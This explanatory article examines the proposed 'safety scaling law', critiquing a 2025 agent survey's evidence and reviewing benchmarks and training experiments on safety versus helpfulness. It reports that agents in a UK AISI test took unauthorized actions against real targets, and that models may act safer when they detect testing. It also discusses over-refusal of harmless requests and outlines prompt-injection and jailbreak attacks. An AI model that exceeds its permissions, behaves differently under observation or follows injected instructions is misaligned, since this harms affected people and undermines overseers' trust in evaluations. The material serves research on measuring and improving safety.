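# The safety scaling law: keeping AI safety measures in step with agent capability

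## What the safety scaling law claims

The safety scaling law is a proposed relationship between an AI model's capability and the safety measures needed to keep its risk acceptable. A more capable model can usually do more damage when something goes wrong, so precautions that were enough for one model may not be enough for its successor. The law would state how much more the successor needs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed the idea under this name in *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, a long survey of research on AI agents.

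Liu and colleagues posted the first version on 31 March 2025 and a revision on 2 August 2025. The revision lists 48 authors, and its abstract calls the work a book. Most of it is about how to build agents. It starts with the components of a single agent, modeled on the human brain, then turns to methods by which agents improve themselves, and then to groups of agents that work together. The fourth and last part deals with safety. Chapter 21, the last before the conclusion, is about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Section 21.1 covers "superalignment", by which Liu and colleagues mean training an agent on one combined objective for task performance, long-term goals and ethical norms. Section 21.2, which fills less than three of the first version's 264 pages, introduces the safety scaling law.

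### Agents and what they can break

A foundation agent is a system, built around a large AI model, that perceives, plans and acts, often using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Liu and colleagues compare the language model to an engine and the agent to the car. Their formal definition also requires the agent to learn continually and pursue long-term objectives without step-by-step supervision. At each step, the agent observes its environment, updates its memory and its picture of the world, then chooses and carries out an action, which changes the environment. The next step starts from that changed environment, including the effects of any mistake.

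Capability is how well a model performs tasks in general. Researchers usually measure it by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Safety measures are the training, tests, filters, monitoring and procedures meant to prevent harm. Helpfulness is how far a model does what its user asks. Safety measures can make even a very capable model less helpful, for example if they cause it to refuse half of all harmless requests.

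A failure can do more harm when a model has tools. If an attacker tricks a chatbot, somebody still has to act on the bad text it produces, whereas a tricked agent may take the action itself. In a prompt injection, for instance, the attacker plants instructions in the model's input, perhaps on a web page that the agent will read. Liu and colleagues describe how such an attack can get an agent to send emails, delete files or make unauthorized transactions, and how an agent can leak private data to an outside service without any sign to its user. Broad permissions make these failures worse. Liu and colleagues propose remedies familiar from computer security: giving the agent only the permissions its task requires, monitoring its use of tools, and asking the user to confirm high-risk actions.

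Risk can therefore change even when the failure rate does not. Suppose a developer holds an agent's failure rate at one task in a thousand while its users move from having it draft letters to having it pay invoices. The expected loss per task goes up. Many safety tests report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful or hostile requests that get a harmful response. ASR measures how often a model fails but not how much harm each failure does.

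### Ordinary scaling laws

The name borrows from one of the better-established empirical findings in machine learning. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as a power law in three quantities: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, and the computing power used for training. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

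A power law here means that loss is proportional to N^(−α), where N is a quantity such as the number of parameters and α is a constant that researchers fit to data. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^(−α). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that loss falls by only a few percent per doubling. An exponent of 0.07, for example, would give a drop of just under 5 percent.

The exponents are small, but they affect practical decisions. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more computing power should use most of it for a bigger model. Model size should grow as compute to the power 0.73 and data as compute to the power 0.27, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 5.4 times larger and about 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after new measurements changed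 the exponents. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarizes their result as equal growth in parameters and data, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each.

Scaling laws of this kind have limits even when the data are good. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out that they are empirical, with no mathematical guarantee that they hold beyond the range of their data. They also predict average performance much better than they predict when a specific ability will appear. This is a problem for safety because the worry is often about one specific ability, such as breaking into computer systems.

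### A relationship without an equation

In the first version of the survey, Liu and colleagues define the safety scaling law as a "mathematical relationship" that gives how much safety measures have to grow, as models become more capable, to keep risk at an acceptable level. They contrast it with the work of Kaplan and Hoffmann, in which performance follows predictable laws as models grow, and write that safety shows "starkly different dynamics".

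Kaplan's law has a measurable quantity on each axis, a functional form, fitted exponents and a stated range. Section 21.2 of the first version has none of these for safety. Its only numbered equation gives the format of a pair of tags that let a user request levels of helpfulness and harmlessness. The caption of its only figure describes model size and capability set against attack success rate, along with a heatmap of benchmark scores, and mentions no fitted curve. The section includes percentages that compare models, but no measure of how much safety effort a given level of capability requires. Liu and colleagues credit a paper by Zhang and colleagues with the "first quantitative relationship" between model power and safety risk. The entry under that citation number in the first version's bibliography is *Agent-Pro*, which, judging by its title, is about agents that learn through reflection.

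The survey also describes the law as two different relationships. The introduction calls it "the interplay between capability and risk", whereas section 21.2 defines it as the link between capability and the safety measures a model requires. Deriving one from the other requires knowing how much risk a given amount of safety effort removes, which the survey does not estimate.

"Acceptable risk" also lacks a unit, though it could have one. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A threshold in that form would at least give "enough" safety effort a definite meaning.

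### Three claims under one name

Section 21.2 uses the law to make three points, each of which needs its own evidence: a claim about how risk behaves, a recommendation to developers, and a judgment that the recommendation will not be enough.

Liu and colleagues claim that risk rises faster than capability. They write of a "nonlinear escalation of safety risks" and cite Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a consensus paper on policy that appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues argue that more capable systems have larger impacts and that people may lose control of autonomous ones, but they don't measure how risk changes with capability. They write that researchers lack consensus on how extreme risks arise. They also report that some aspects of robustness, meaning reliable behavior in new situations, improve with model scale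 while others stay flat or get worse. Even if risk is nonlinear, it doesn't have to rise faster than capability, because a risk that climbs steeply at first and then levels off is also nonlinear.

Liu and colleagues recommend in their survey that safety measures "evolve proportionally" to capability. Later in the section they endorse the AI-45° law, which has much the same content. No measurement of existing models could refute a recommendation, but this one presupposes that safety and capability can be measured on comparable scales. One possible scale is money. Bengio and colleagues ask large companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. This sets a fixed minimum ratio of safety spending to total spending, but keeping to that ratio may not hold risk constant.

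Liu and colleagues conclude that safety "requires more than proportional investment" and that the field needs "architectural innovations", new designs that change how risk depends on capability. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep pace, because if proportional effort is not enough, a developer who follows that advice will see safety fall further behind capability with every new model. One could read the advice as a minimum to meet until better designs arrive. Their evidence for the conclusion comes largely from comparisons between finished models, which can show how safe each model turned out but not how safe it would have been if its developer had spent twice as much on safety.

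### A worked example with exponents

A simple model shows how the claims relate. It is an illustration, and not one that Liu and colleagues give. Let the potential harm from a model grow with its capability C as C^a. Let safety effort S divide that harm by S^b. The remaining risk R is then

R = k · C^a / S^b

where k is a constant. To hold R fixed as C grows, S has to grow as C^(a/b). Everything turns on the ratio of the two exponents.

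| a | b | Effort needed when capability doubles | Effort needed after ten doublings | Risk per doubling if effort only doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 times | about 1,050,000 times | doubles |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 1,024 times | stays constant |
| 1 | 2 | about 1.4 times | 32 times | halves |

Increasing safety effort in proportion to capability holds risk constant only when a equals b. If a is larger, risk still rises, and if b is larger, the developer does more than necessary. These differences are modest after one doubling of capability but very large after ten.

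In these terms, risk outruns capability if a is greater than 1, and proportional effort is not enough if a is greater than b. Neither claim implies the other. With a = 2 and b = 3, potential harm quadruples each time capability doubles, but effort has to grow only about 1.6 times. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, potential harm grows more slowly than capability, but effort must still quadruple. So even solid proof that risk escalates would not establish how much safety work is needed. The call for new architectures is a call to change the exponents instead of raising S. A design that strictly limits what an agent can touch might lower a, and a training method that gets more protection from each unit of effort might raise b. With a = 2, raising b from 1 to 2 means that effort has to double, rather than quadruple, each time capability doubles.

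Whether safety effort is proportional to capability also depends on how capability is measured. Suppose that safety effort must grow with the square of the number of parameters. Under Hoffmann's recipe, training compute also grows with roughly the square of the number of parameters, so the same effort is roughly proportional to compute. Benchmark scores are even harder to use as a measure, because a model that scores 60 percent cannot double its score.

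The curve also doesn't have to be a power law. The essay *safety tax functions*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, separates "once-and-done" problems from ongoing ones such as computer security, where each advance opens new lines of attack and defenders never finish. The effort a once-and-done problem requires levels off after someone finds the solution, even if it was rising steadily in the early data.

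Canale has developed the power-law version furthest. For each type of risk, Canale defines an "alignment burden", the effort a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target, and models it as proportional to N^α, where N is capability. The exponent α corresponds to a/b above. Effort can mean the number of failures found with a fixed testing budget, the data or compute spent on safety training, or the capability lost, and these measures can give different results. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, scaling helps when α is below 1, but when α is above 1 the burden outgrows the budget and the developer accumulates a debt.

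Canale found no earlier paper that measured this burden directly, though some fit slopes to related quantities. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports that, across 18 open models, the rate of safe plans rose with model size about half as fast as the rate of workable plans. That slope describes the safety of finished models and leaves out effort. Canale's own small-scale measurements include effort. For text classifiers from the Pythia family, the compute needed to push attack success below 10 percent grew as N^0.60. For Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions, while the result for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was undetermined. The settled values are all below 1, which is encouraging, but Canale does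 not claim that they carry over to frontier models, and in the Qwen tests the slopes rose toward 1 at the larger sizes.

That rise is worth taking seriously because a developer has to deal with several risks at once, and when several power laws add up, the one with the largest exponent eventually dominates. As an invented example, suppose one risk requires effort of 100 · C^0.5 and a second requires C^1.5. At C = 1, the first risk accounts for 99 percent of the total effort. At C = 100 the two are equal, and at C = 10,000 the second accounts for 99 percent. A curve fitted only to models below C = 100 would show effort growing more slowly than capability, and would badly underestimate the effort that later models require.

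## Comparisons of existing models: are more capable ones safer?

In the first version of the survey, Liu and colleagues draw four conclusions from comparing finished models. Commercial models, whose weights are private, are usually safer than open models, whose weights anyone can download. Among commercial models, safety and performance "often show an inverse relationship", while among open models the better performers tend to be safer. Model size is only weakly related to safety. Multimodal models, which take images or other media as well as text, become somewhat less safe when they are trained to handle images.

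They credit all four conclusions to *SafeBench* (2024), a safety benchmark for multimodal models by Ying, Liu and colleagues. Three match that source, but the conclusion about performance and safety, the most relevant to the law, does not.

### What SafeBench measured

Ying and colleagues tested 15 open and 6 commercial models on 2,300 harmful requests, each a text paired with an image. The requests cover 23 kinds of risk. For each kind, language models wrote 1,000 candidates, GPT-4o scored them for feasibility, harmfulness and fit with what a multimodal model can do, and the top 100 went into the benchmark. The requests are direct and use no tricks to get around a refusal.

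A jury of five small open language models grades the responses. Each juror first decides alone whether a response is harmful and rates it from 0 to 5, then reads the other jurors' assessments and may change its verdict. The majority vote gives the ASR. The average rating gives a score from 0 to 100 that Ying and colleagues call the Safety Risk Index (SRI). Despite the name, a higher SRI is safer. The SRI can distinguish a response with detailed instructions from one that only recommends a book, while ASR counts both as failures. The jury's verdicts agreed closely with those of five human volunteers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

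The commercial models were safer on average, with an ASR of about 2 percent compared with about 28 percent for the open models, a gap of 26.38 points. Among the commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate at 0.7 percent and GPT-4o the highest at 3.4 percent. The open models varied so much that their average describes few of them. Microsoft's small Phi models averaged 2.45 percent, within the commercial range, while Qwen2-VL-2B gave harmful responses to 55.1 percent of requests. ShareGPT4V, at 38.8 percent, is described as the worst open model in both the paper's prose and the SafeBench project page, but three models did worse in the paper's results table.

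### The relationship the survey reversed

Comparisons within a model family are more informative because the two models at least share a developer. The table below gives scores from SafeBench's main results. The second model in each pair performs better, is newer or is larger.

| Pair | What changes | ASR (%) | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | stronger | 1.5 → 0.7 | 98.5 → 99.3 |
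| Gemini 1.5 Flash → Gemini 1.5 Pro | stronger | 2.8 → 2.6 | 97.2 → 97.1 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | stronger | 0.8 → 3.4 | 98.4 → 96.1 |
| Phi-3-Vision → Phi-3.5-Vision | newer | 1.2 → 3.7 | 98.7 → 96.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat → Qwen2-VL-7B | newer | 10.4 → 36.4 | 90.3 → 71.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B → Qwen2-VL-7B | larger | 55.1 → 36.4 | 58.0 → 71.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna 7B → 13B | larger | 40.6 → 21.7 | 67.1 → 81.2 |

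Among the commercial families, only GPT shows the inverse relationship between capability and safety that Liu and colleagues report. The more capable Claude model was also safer, and the two Gemini models were almost equally safe. All six commercial models scored so close to the top of the scale that any relationship would be hard to detect.

Ying and colleagues concluded that open models with stronger general performance were often less safe, whereas the first version of the survey reports the opposite. Besides the Phi and Qwen generations, Ying and colleagues cite three models from different families. Earlier research had ranked Qwen2-VL-7B first of the three in general performance, followed by MiniCPM-V 2.6 and then GLM-4V. Their safety scores were in the reverse order, with GLM-4V at 89.3, MiniCPM-V 2.6 at 74.9 and Qwen2-VL-7B at 71.8.

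The last two rows of the table give some support to the survey's version. Within a single generation of a family, the larger model was clearly safer, which Ying and colleagues describe as a positive correlation between size and safety, other things being equal. But they had only two such pairs. On the same benchmark, more capable models were safer when the comparison was between sizes within a generation, but often less safe when it was between generations or developers.

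The mix-up may have started with the survey's figure. In the first version, Liu and colleagues attribute their conclusions to Ying and colleagues but illustrate them with other data: attack results from a different study, capability scores from the ranking site Artificial Analysis, and a heatmap of ordinary benchmark scores. The caption and the text also give different panels for model size. The text cites the heatmap for the relationship between safety and performance, but the heatmap contains no safety measure.

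### Size and multimodal training

The survey's other two conclusions are better supported. The largest open model in SafeBench, InternVL with 25.5 billion parameters, scored 82.1 on the SRI, while Phi-3-Vision scored 98.7 with 4.2 billion. Ying and colleagues attribute Phi's higher score to the quality of its training data, citing its developer's documentation, but they did not test this by varying the data.

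In a comparison of six groups of multimodal models with the text-only language models inside them, every multimodal model except Yi-VL-6B had the higher attack success rate (ASR). The language models had mostly learned to refuse harmful requests before release, and the later training on images seems to have partly weakened this tendency. Images also give attackers a second way to elicit harmful responses.

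How much safety a model loses depends on its developer's methods. Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 2.6 are built on the same language model, but their attack success rates (ASRs) were 36.4 and 30.5 percent. The older Qwen-VL was much safer than Qwen2-VL-7B, even though its underlying language model was less safe. The newer Qwen2-Audio was safer than Qwen-Audio when both received only sound, with an ASR of 12 to 15 percent against 28 to 29 percent. But Qwen2-Audio's ASR rose to 58 percent when the testers added a line of text that pressed the model to comply.

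### Percentages without a source

In the first version of the survey, Liu and colleagues also write that commercial models score 29 percent higher on safety but 15 percent lower on performance, and that the Phi series reaches 91 percent of commercial models' safety at 40 percent lower computing cost. They credit these figures to Ying and colleagues, but none of the figures appears in the main text of SafeBench or on the project page. The supplements the paper refers to contain prompts, definitions and more detail on the same safety scores.

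Some of these figures can be checked against the results table. The average commercial SRI is about 26 percent above the open average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is about 28 percent above it, so the 29 percent figure is close. The 91 percent figure is wrong, because the Phi models averaged 97.7 and the commercial models 97.8, which makes Phi's share nearly 100 percent. The other two figures could not come from these results, because the benchmark doesn't measure general performance or computing cost.

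Four more figures have no citation of their own in the first version. Model size supposedly explains 42 percent of the variance in safety and data quality 68 percent. These add up to 110 percent, so they cannot be separate shares of one total. They could overlap if each is the share that one factor explains when taken alone and the two factors are correlated, but then comparing them does little to show which factor matters more. Both interpretations also require a numerical measure of data quality, and SafeBench has none. Multimodal models supposedly fail 2.1 times as often "during visual grounding", when they connect words to parts of an image, and components called cross-modal attention heads supposedly account for 71 percent of harmful outputs. Ying and colleagues did not examine the inner components of any model. Without a source, none of these four numbers should count as evidence about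 the law.

### Who found that stronger models are riskier?

Liu and colleagues cite "Zhang et al." for the claim that more capable models are inherently more vulnerable, and the citation leads to *Agent-Pro*. In the caption of the survey's figure, however, they describe the same reference as a study of how well language models withstand attacks.

They may have meant *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024). This is an inference from the first author's surname, the subject and the kind of data in the figure, which averages ASR over several attacks. *ASB* tested 13 language models as agents in ten settings, including finance and online shopping, with more than 400 tools. The attacks plant hostile instructions in the user's request, a tool's output, the agent's memory or its system prompt. The most effective kind succeeded 84.30 percent of the time on average, and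 existing defenses helped little.

If this is the right source, its scoring rule affects how to read the survey's claim. An attack counts as successful only if the agent uses all of the attacker's chosen tools. A weak model may fail to do so because it cannot use the tools properly, so its incompetence looks like safety. ASR could therefore rise with capability even if the stronger model's safeguards were no worse. The danger to users would still be real, since an agent that can finish the attacker's task does more harm than one that gets stuck halfway. But the rise in ASR would be weak support for the word "inherently", because better safeguards might remove the difference.

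The origin of the "Safety-Performance Index" that Liu and colleagues attribute to the same work remains unknown. Zhang and colleagues introduce a metric for the balance between usefulness and security, but they call it Net Resilient Performance. SafeBench's SRI has a similar abbreviation but measures only safety. The first version of the survey gives no formula for the index.

### The choice of safety test

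Whether more capable models are safer depends on what counts as safety. On many safety benchmarks, general capability explains most of the difference between models' scores. To check this, a researcher can collect many models' results on ordinary benchmarks, find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for most of the variation, and use it as a capability score to correlate with each safety benchmark. Stronger models tend to appear safer on benchmarks that reward true answers to difficult questions, but less safe on those that test whether a model could help with a dangerous task, because the ability itself counts against the model. A developer who reports only benchmarks of the first kind can present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

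*In-depth Analysis*, by the AI testing company Giskard, compares models' safety scores with their ratings on LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. More capable models were generally safer, but differences in rating accounted for only 30 percent of the variation in safety scores, and for 1 percent of the variation in bias scores. Models that reason at length before answering were not safer overall than those that don't.

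SafeBench has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Phi-3.5-Vision was slightly safer than GPT-4o by SRI but slightly less safe by ASR. The problem is more serious for Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniCPM-V 2.6. On direct requests, Qwen-VL-Chat had an ASR of 10.4 percent, against 30.5 percent for MiniCPM-V 2.6. Ying and colleagues then applied three jailbreaks, which reword or disguise a request to get past a model's refusals. Qwen-VL-Chat's ASR rose to between 50 and 68 percent and it lost its advantage, so a developer who chose it for its score on direct requests would have gained no protection from a determined attacker.

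### Newer models

The models in SafeBench are two years old. In a safety report from January 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues tested seven newer ones, two of them image generators. The table gives their results for the five language models as percentages, where higher is safer.

| Model | Standard benchmarks | Under attack | 18 languages | Regulatory compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59 | 54.26 | 77.50 | 90.22 |
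| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06 | 41.17 | 67.00 | 73.54 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09 | 31.43 | 51.75 | 64.58 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19 | 33.42 | 64.00 | 77.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60 | 46.39 | 45.97 | 45.97 |

GPT-5.2 came first on every test, but the order of the other four models changed from test to test. Doubao 1.8 was third on standard benchmarks and last under attack. Grok 4.1 Fast was second under attack and last on the other three tests, though Ma and colleagues describe it as last or near-last throughout. Every model scored at least 20 points lower under attack than on the standard benchmarks, and Doubao scored 50 points lower. Ma and colleagues did not compare these scores with a measure of capability. With five models from five developers, such a comparison would mostly have shown how the developers differ.

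GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a sharper example. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Two models of roughly similar ability thus behaved in opposite ways, which would be strange if capability determined the level of risk. The unfinished benchmark also shows that refusals can hide a model's capability, so the measurements of capability and safety in such a comparison are not independent.

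SaferAI's result concerns refusals, which developers can control more in closed models than in open ones. Z.ai can add protections to its own hosted service, but anyone who runs the weights on other hardware can remove them. The Next Web also reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers of those models can at least patch them, because they still control the weights.

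Within one company, newer models can look steadily safer. The security company Snyk runs models as agents against attackers who adapt their methods, and gives each model a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* (2026) lists August 2026 scores of 221 for GPT-5, 136 for GPT-5.2, 92 for GPT-5.5 and 83 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Ying and colleagues saw the reverse when Qwen moved to a new generation. OpenAI's models presumably became more capable over that period, but the company's safety methods also had time to improve, and we can't separate the two effects using these scores.

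### Safer, or better at spotting a test?

A model may also fail less often in testing because it suspects it is being tested. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute showed how hard it can be to tell what a model believes about its situation. In July 2026 the institute gave several models a cybersecurity challenge. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions.

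Axios reported in August that the researchers did not yet know when the agents had understood that their actions were real, or to what extent they had believed they were in a fictional test.

The same uncertainty would affect a comparison between models. Suppose a newer model took fewer such actions in the same challenge. That would be good news if it also took fewer in real use. But if it took fewer partly because it detected signs of a test, the result would overstate its safety. The overstatement could grow with capability, since a more capable model may be better at detecting those signs. Measured safety could then rise with capability while behavior in real use stayed the same or got worse.

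### What is missing from the comparisons

None of these comparisons includes how much safety work went into each model, so they cannot determine the exponents a and b in the earlier formula, R = k · C^a / S^b. Suppose a new model is twice as capable as the last one and poses half the risk. This result fits a = 1 and b = 1 if the developer quadrupled its safety effort, a = 2 and b = 1 if effort rose eightfold, and a = 2 and b = 3 if effort doubled. These cases imply very different increases in safety effort for the next model, and comparing the two finished models cannot show which case is correct.

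Adding more models to the plot would not solve this, because developers also differ in their training data, how they filter requests and when they released each model. A later release benefits from both better general methods and better safety methods. To separate their effects, researchers have to start from the same model and change one thing at a time.

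## Experiments on training and scale: what safety costs in helpfulness

In the first version of the survey, Liu and colleagues write that models optimized for helpfulness have 37 percent more safety-critical failures. They credit the figure to "Ruan et al.", probably the 2023 paper that introduced the agent benchmark ToolEmu, but it is only the survey's claim until someone traces it to its source. They don't say which models they mean, how the models were optimized, or what baseline the 37 percent refers to.

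The underlying question is still a good one. Researchers can address it by training a single model to be more helpful or more cautious and testing the model before and after.

### How preference optimization works

Most of these experiments use preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses so that it favors the preferred one. Suppose a user asks how to get onto a neighbor's wifi. Response A suggests asking the neighbor for the password and declines to explain how to break in. Response B explains how to break in. A person or another model marks A as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version of the method, then works as follows:

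1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model.
2. Both models compute how likely they would be to write A and how likely they would be to write B.
3. The training program calculates a margin m, which is how much more the new model favors A over B than the reference model does: m = log[p(A)/p_ref(A)] − log[p(B)/p_ref(B)].
4. It turns the margin into a loss, −log σ(βm), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant that the developer chooses.
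5. It adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process with thousands of other pairs.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, m rises to 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. With a smaller β, the probabilities must move further to reduce the loss by the same amount, so the model can drift further from its starting point.

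Nothing in this procedure is specific to safety. If the labeler had preferred B because it answers the question, the same steps would have made the model more helpful and less safe. The label also doesn't record why the labeler preferred one response, so a model could learn from this pair to refuse to help with break-ins, or to refuse any question about wifi.

### Safety training on a single model

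*Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven such methods on Falcon 11B, an open model. The training used 47,077 pairs, each with a safer and a less safe response to the same prompt. Before this training, the model responded safely to 64 percent of direct harmful requests, and attacks meant to get past its refusals succeeded 46 percent of the time. Seven of the methods raised the rate of safe responses to direct requests above 99 percent and cut the attacks' success rate to about 1 percent or less. One method, ORPO, hardly improved the responses to direct requests.

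In Alami and colleagues' experiments on Falcon 11B, the clearest loss from safety training was in following instructions. The version with the best safety score on direct requests, trained with a method called IPO, scored 27.4 percent on a test of this ability, down from 38.7 percent before safety training. Alami and colleagues report that safety came at the expense of general ability, especially in mathematics, and the survey repeats this, but Falcon 11B had almost no mathematical ability to lose. It scored only 1.2 percent on the MATH benchmark before safety training, and its safety-trained versions scored between 0 and 1.5 percent.

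Alami and colleagues judged noise contrastive alignment (Safe-NCA) the best balance between safety and performance. Its loss function includes terms that compare each response separately with the reference model, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. The Safe-NCA model scored slightly above the original on five of six general benchmarks, including MATH, but attacks still succeeded 3.5 percent of the time. Many developers would prefer the version trained with robust DPO, a variant of DPO, which had an attack success rate of 0.06 percent and averaged less than half a point below Safe-NCA on the six benchmarks. None of these benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, which is the most obvious way for safety training to make an assistant less helpful.

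### Separate settings for helpfulness and safety

The best balance may also differ from user to user. Tuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models*, tried to make it adjustable by adding a pair of control tokens to each request:

`[helpful = s_hp][harmless = s_sf]`

Here s_hp and s_sf are numerical targets for the response's helpfulness and safety. In the survey's example, a scientist who asks how to make a potion should get accurate technical information, while a teenager who asks the same thing should get cautious, harmless suggestions.

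Tuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to follow numbers specifying how safe and how helpful a response should be. They had the model write several responses to each prompt, and two scoring models rated the responses for helpfulness and safety. The researchers kept prompts that had produced several kinds of extreme response, then trained the model to write each response when it received the matching numbers. After training, changing the numbers had a weak effect. With the best all-round method, raising the requested safety produced a safer response 73 percent of the time, and raising the requested helpfulness produced a more helpful one 65 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

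Liu and colleagues give three reasons why the two settings are hard to control separately. First, the right balance is unclear for some prompts. For example, a request for a person's net worth could be idle curiosity or an invasion of privacy. Second, a model may have learned a fixed trade-off in earlier training. Llama 2's chat version favors safety so strongly that it rarely wrote the helpful but unsafe responses that Tuan and colleagues needed as examples. Third, many training examples are both safe and helpful, so the model has little chance to learn the difference.

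In the data that Tuan and colleagues generated, safer responses tended to get higher helpfulness scores, the opposite of a trade-off. The correlation between the two scores was 0.58, or 0.70 when the researchers compared rankings. The scoring partly explains this. The scoring models used in training gave a refusal that directed the user to crisis services top marks for both safety and helpfulness, while a second set of scoring models rated the same refusal unhelpful. Whether safety seems to reduce helpfulness therefore depends partly on how researchers define helpfulness.

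### Agents that act through tools

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied this overlap directly, in agents rather than chat. The experiments used ToolEmu's 144 tasks, in which one language model simulates the tools, so an agent can delete files or move money without real consequences. Another language model reads the record and scores the agent from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness.

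Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that a careless agent could carry out dangerously. In one, the user asks for a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient but doesn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and updated the record, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. The table shows typical scores for different kinds of behavior.

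| Agent's behavior | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Notices missing information and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Completes the task directly with minor risks | 2 | 3 |
| Gathers information first, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

ToolEmu's original helpfulness score largely measured whether the agent had finished the task safely. Plaut removed the references to safety from the scoring instructions, and the helpfulness and safety scores then had almost no correlation in the training data. If the 37 percent figure comes from ToolEmu, the original scoring makes it more puzzling, because unsafe agents should have received lower helpfulness scores.

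To build the training data, Plaut ran 27 models on every task and paired records whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut then used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in five ways: on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on safety and then helpfulness, in the reverse order, and on the average of both scores. Half the tasks were used for training and half for testing. Plaut used two models as evaluators and scored each trained model with the one that had not scored its training data, which made it harder for a model to do well by learning one evaluator's quirks.

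Plaut expected the four models to start out safe and lose much of their safety in helpfulness training, as earlier studies of chat models had found. Instead, all four behaved unsafely from the beginning, usually acting at the first opportunity without checking for missing information. Their developers' safety training had apparently not carried over to this kind of task. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first, then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

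persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness alone) / (safety after safety alone − safety after helpfulness alone)

For example, if safety is 1.2 after helpfulness training alone, 2.7 after safety training alone and 2.46 after both, persistence is 84 percent. Plaut's average was also 84 percent at both values of β, with individual models ranging from 64 to 105 percent. When helpfulness training came first, only 4 to 11 percent of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training.

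This persistence is good news for a developer who wants to add skills to a safe agent, but the explanation is uncertain. DPO holds a model near its starting point, but that does not seem to be the reason, because the first stage of training had the same constraint and changed the models much more. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behavior may overlap enough for a safety-trained model to be close to a local optimum for both. The helpfulness training may also have been ineffective, which Plaut doubts but has not ruled out.

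### Trend lines and frontiers

Safety training still reduced helpfulness, even though its effects persisted. When Plaut plotted how much each form of training changed a model's safety and helpfulness, the points fell near a downward-sloping line with an R² of 0.77. This means that a straight line accounts for 77 percent of the variation in one score's changes, given the other's. R² doesn't measure how much helpfulness a model loses for each point of safety, which depends on the line's slope. Training on both scores at once only produced another point along the same line.

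This line is not necessarily a frontier, which is the set of best combinations of safety and helpfulness that anyone can reach. On a frontier, any further gain in safety reduces helpfulness, and vice versa. A developer who makes a model more cautious may only be moving along it. A method moves the frontier only if it reaches a combination that was previously out of reach, such as more safety at the same level of helpfulness.

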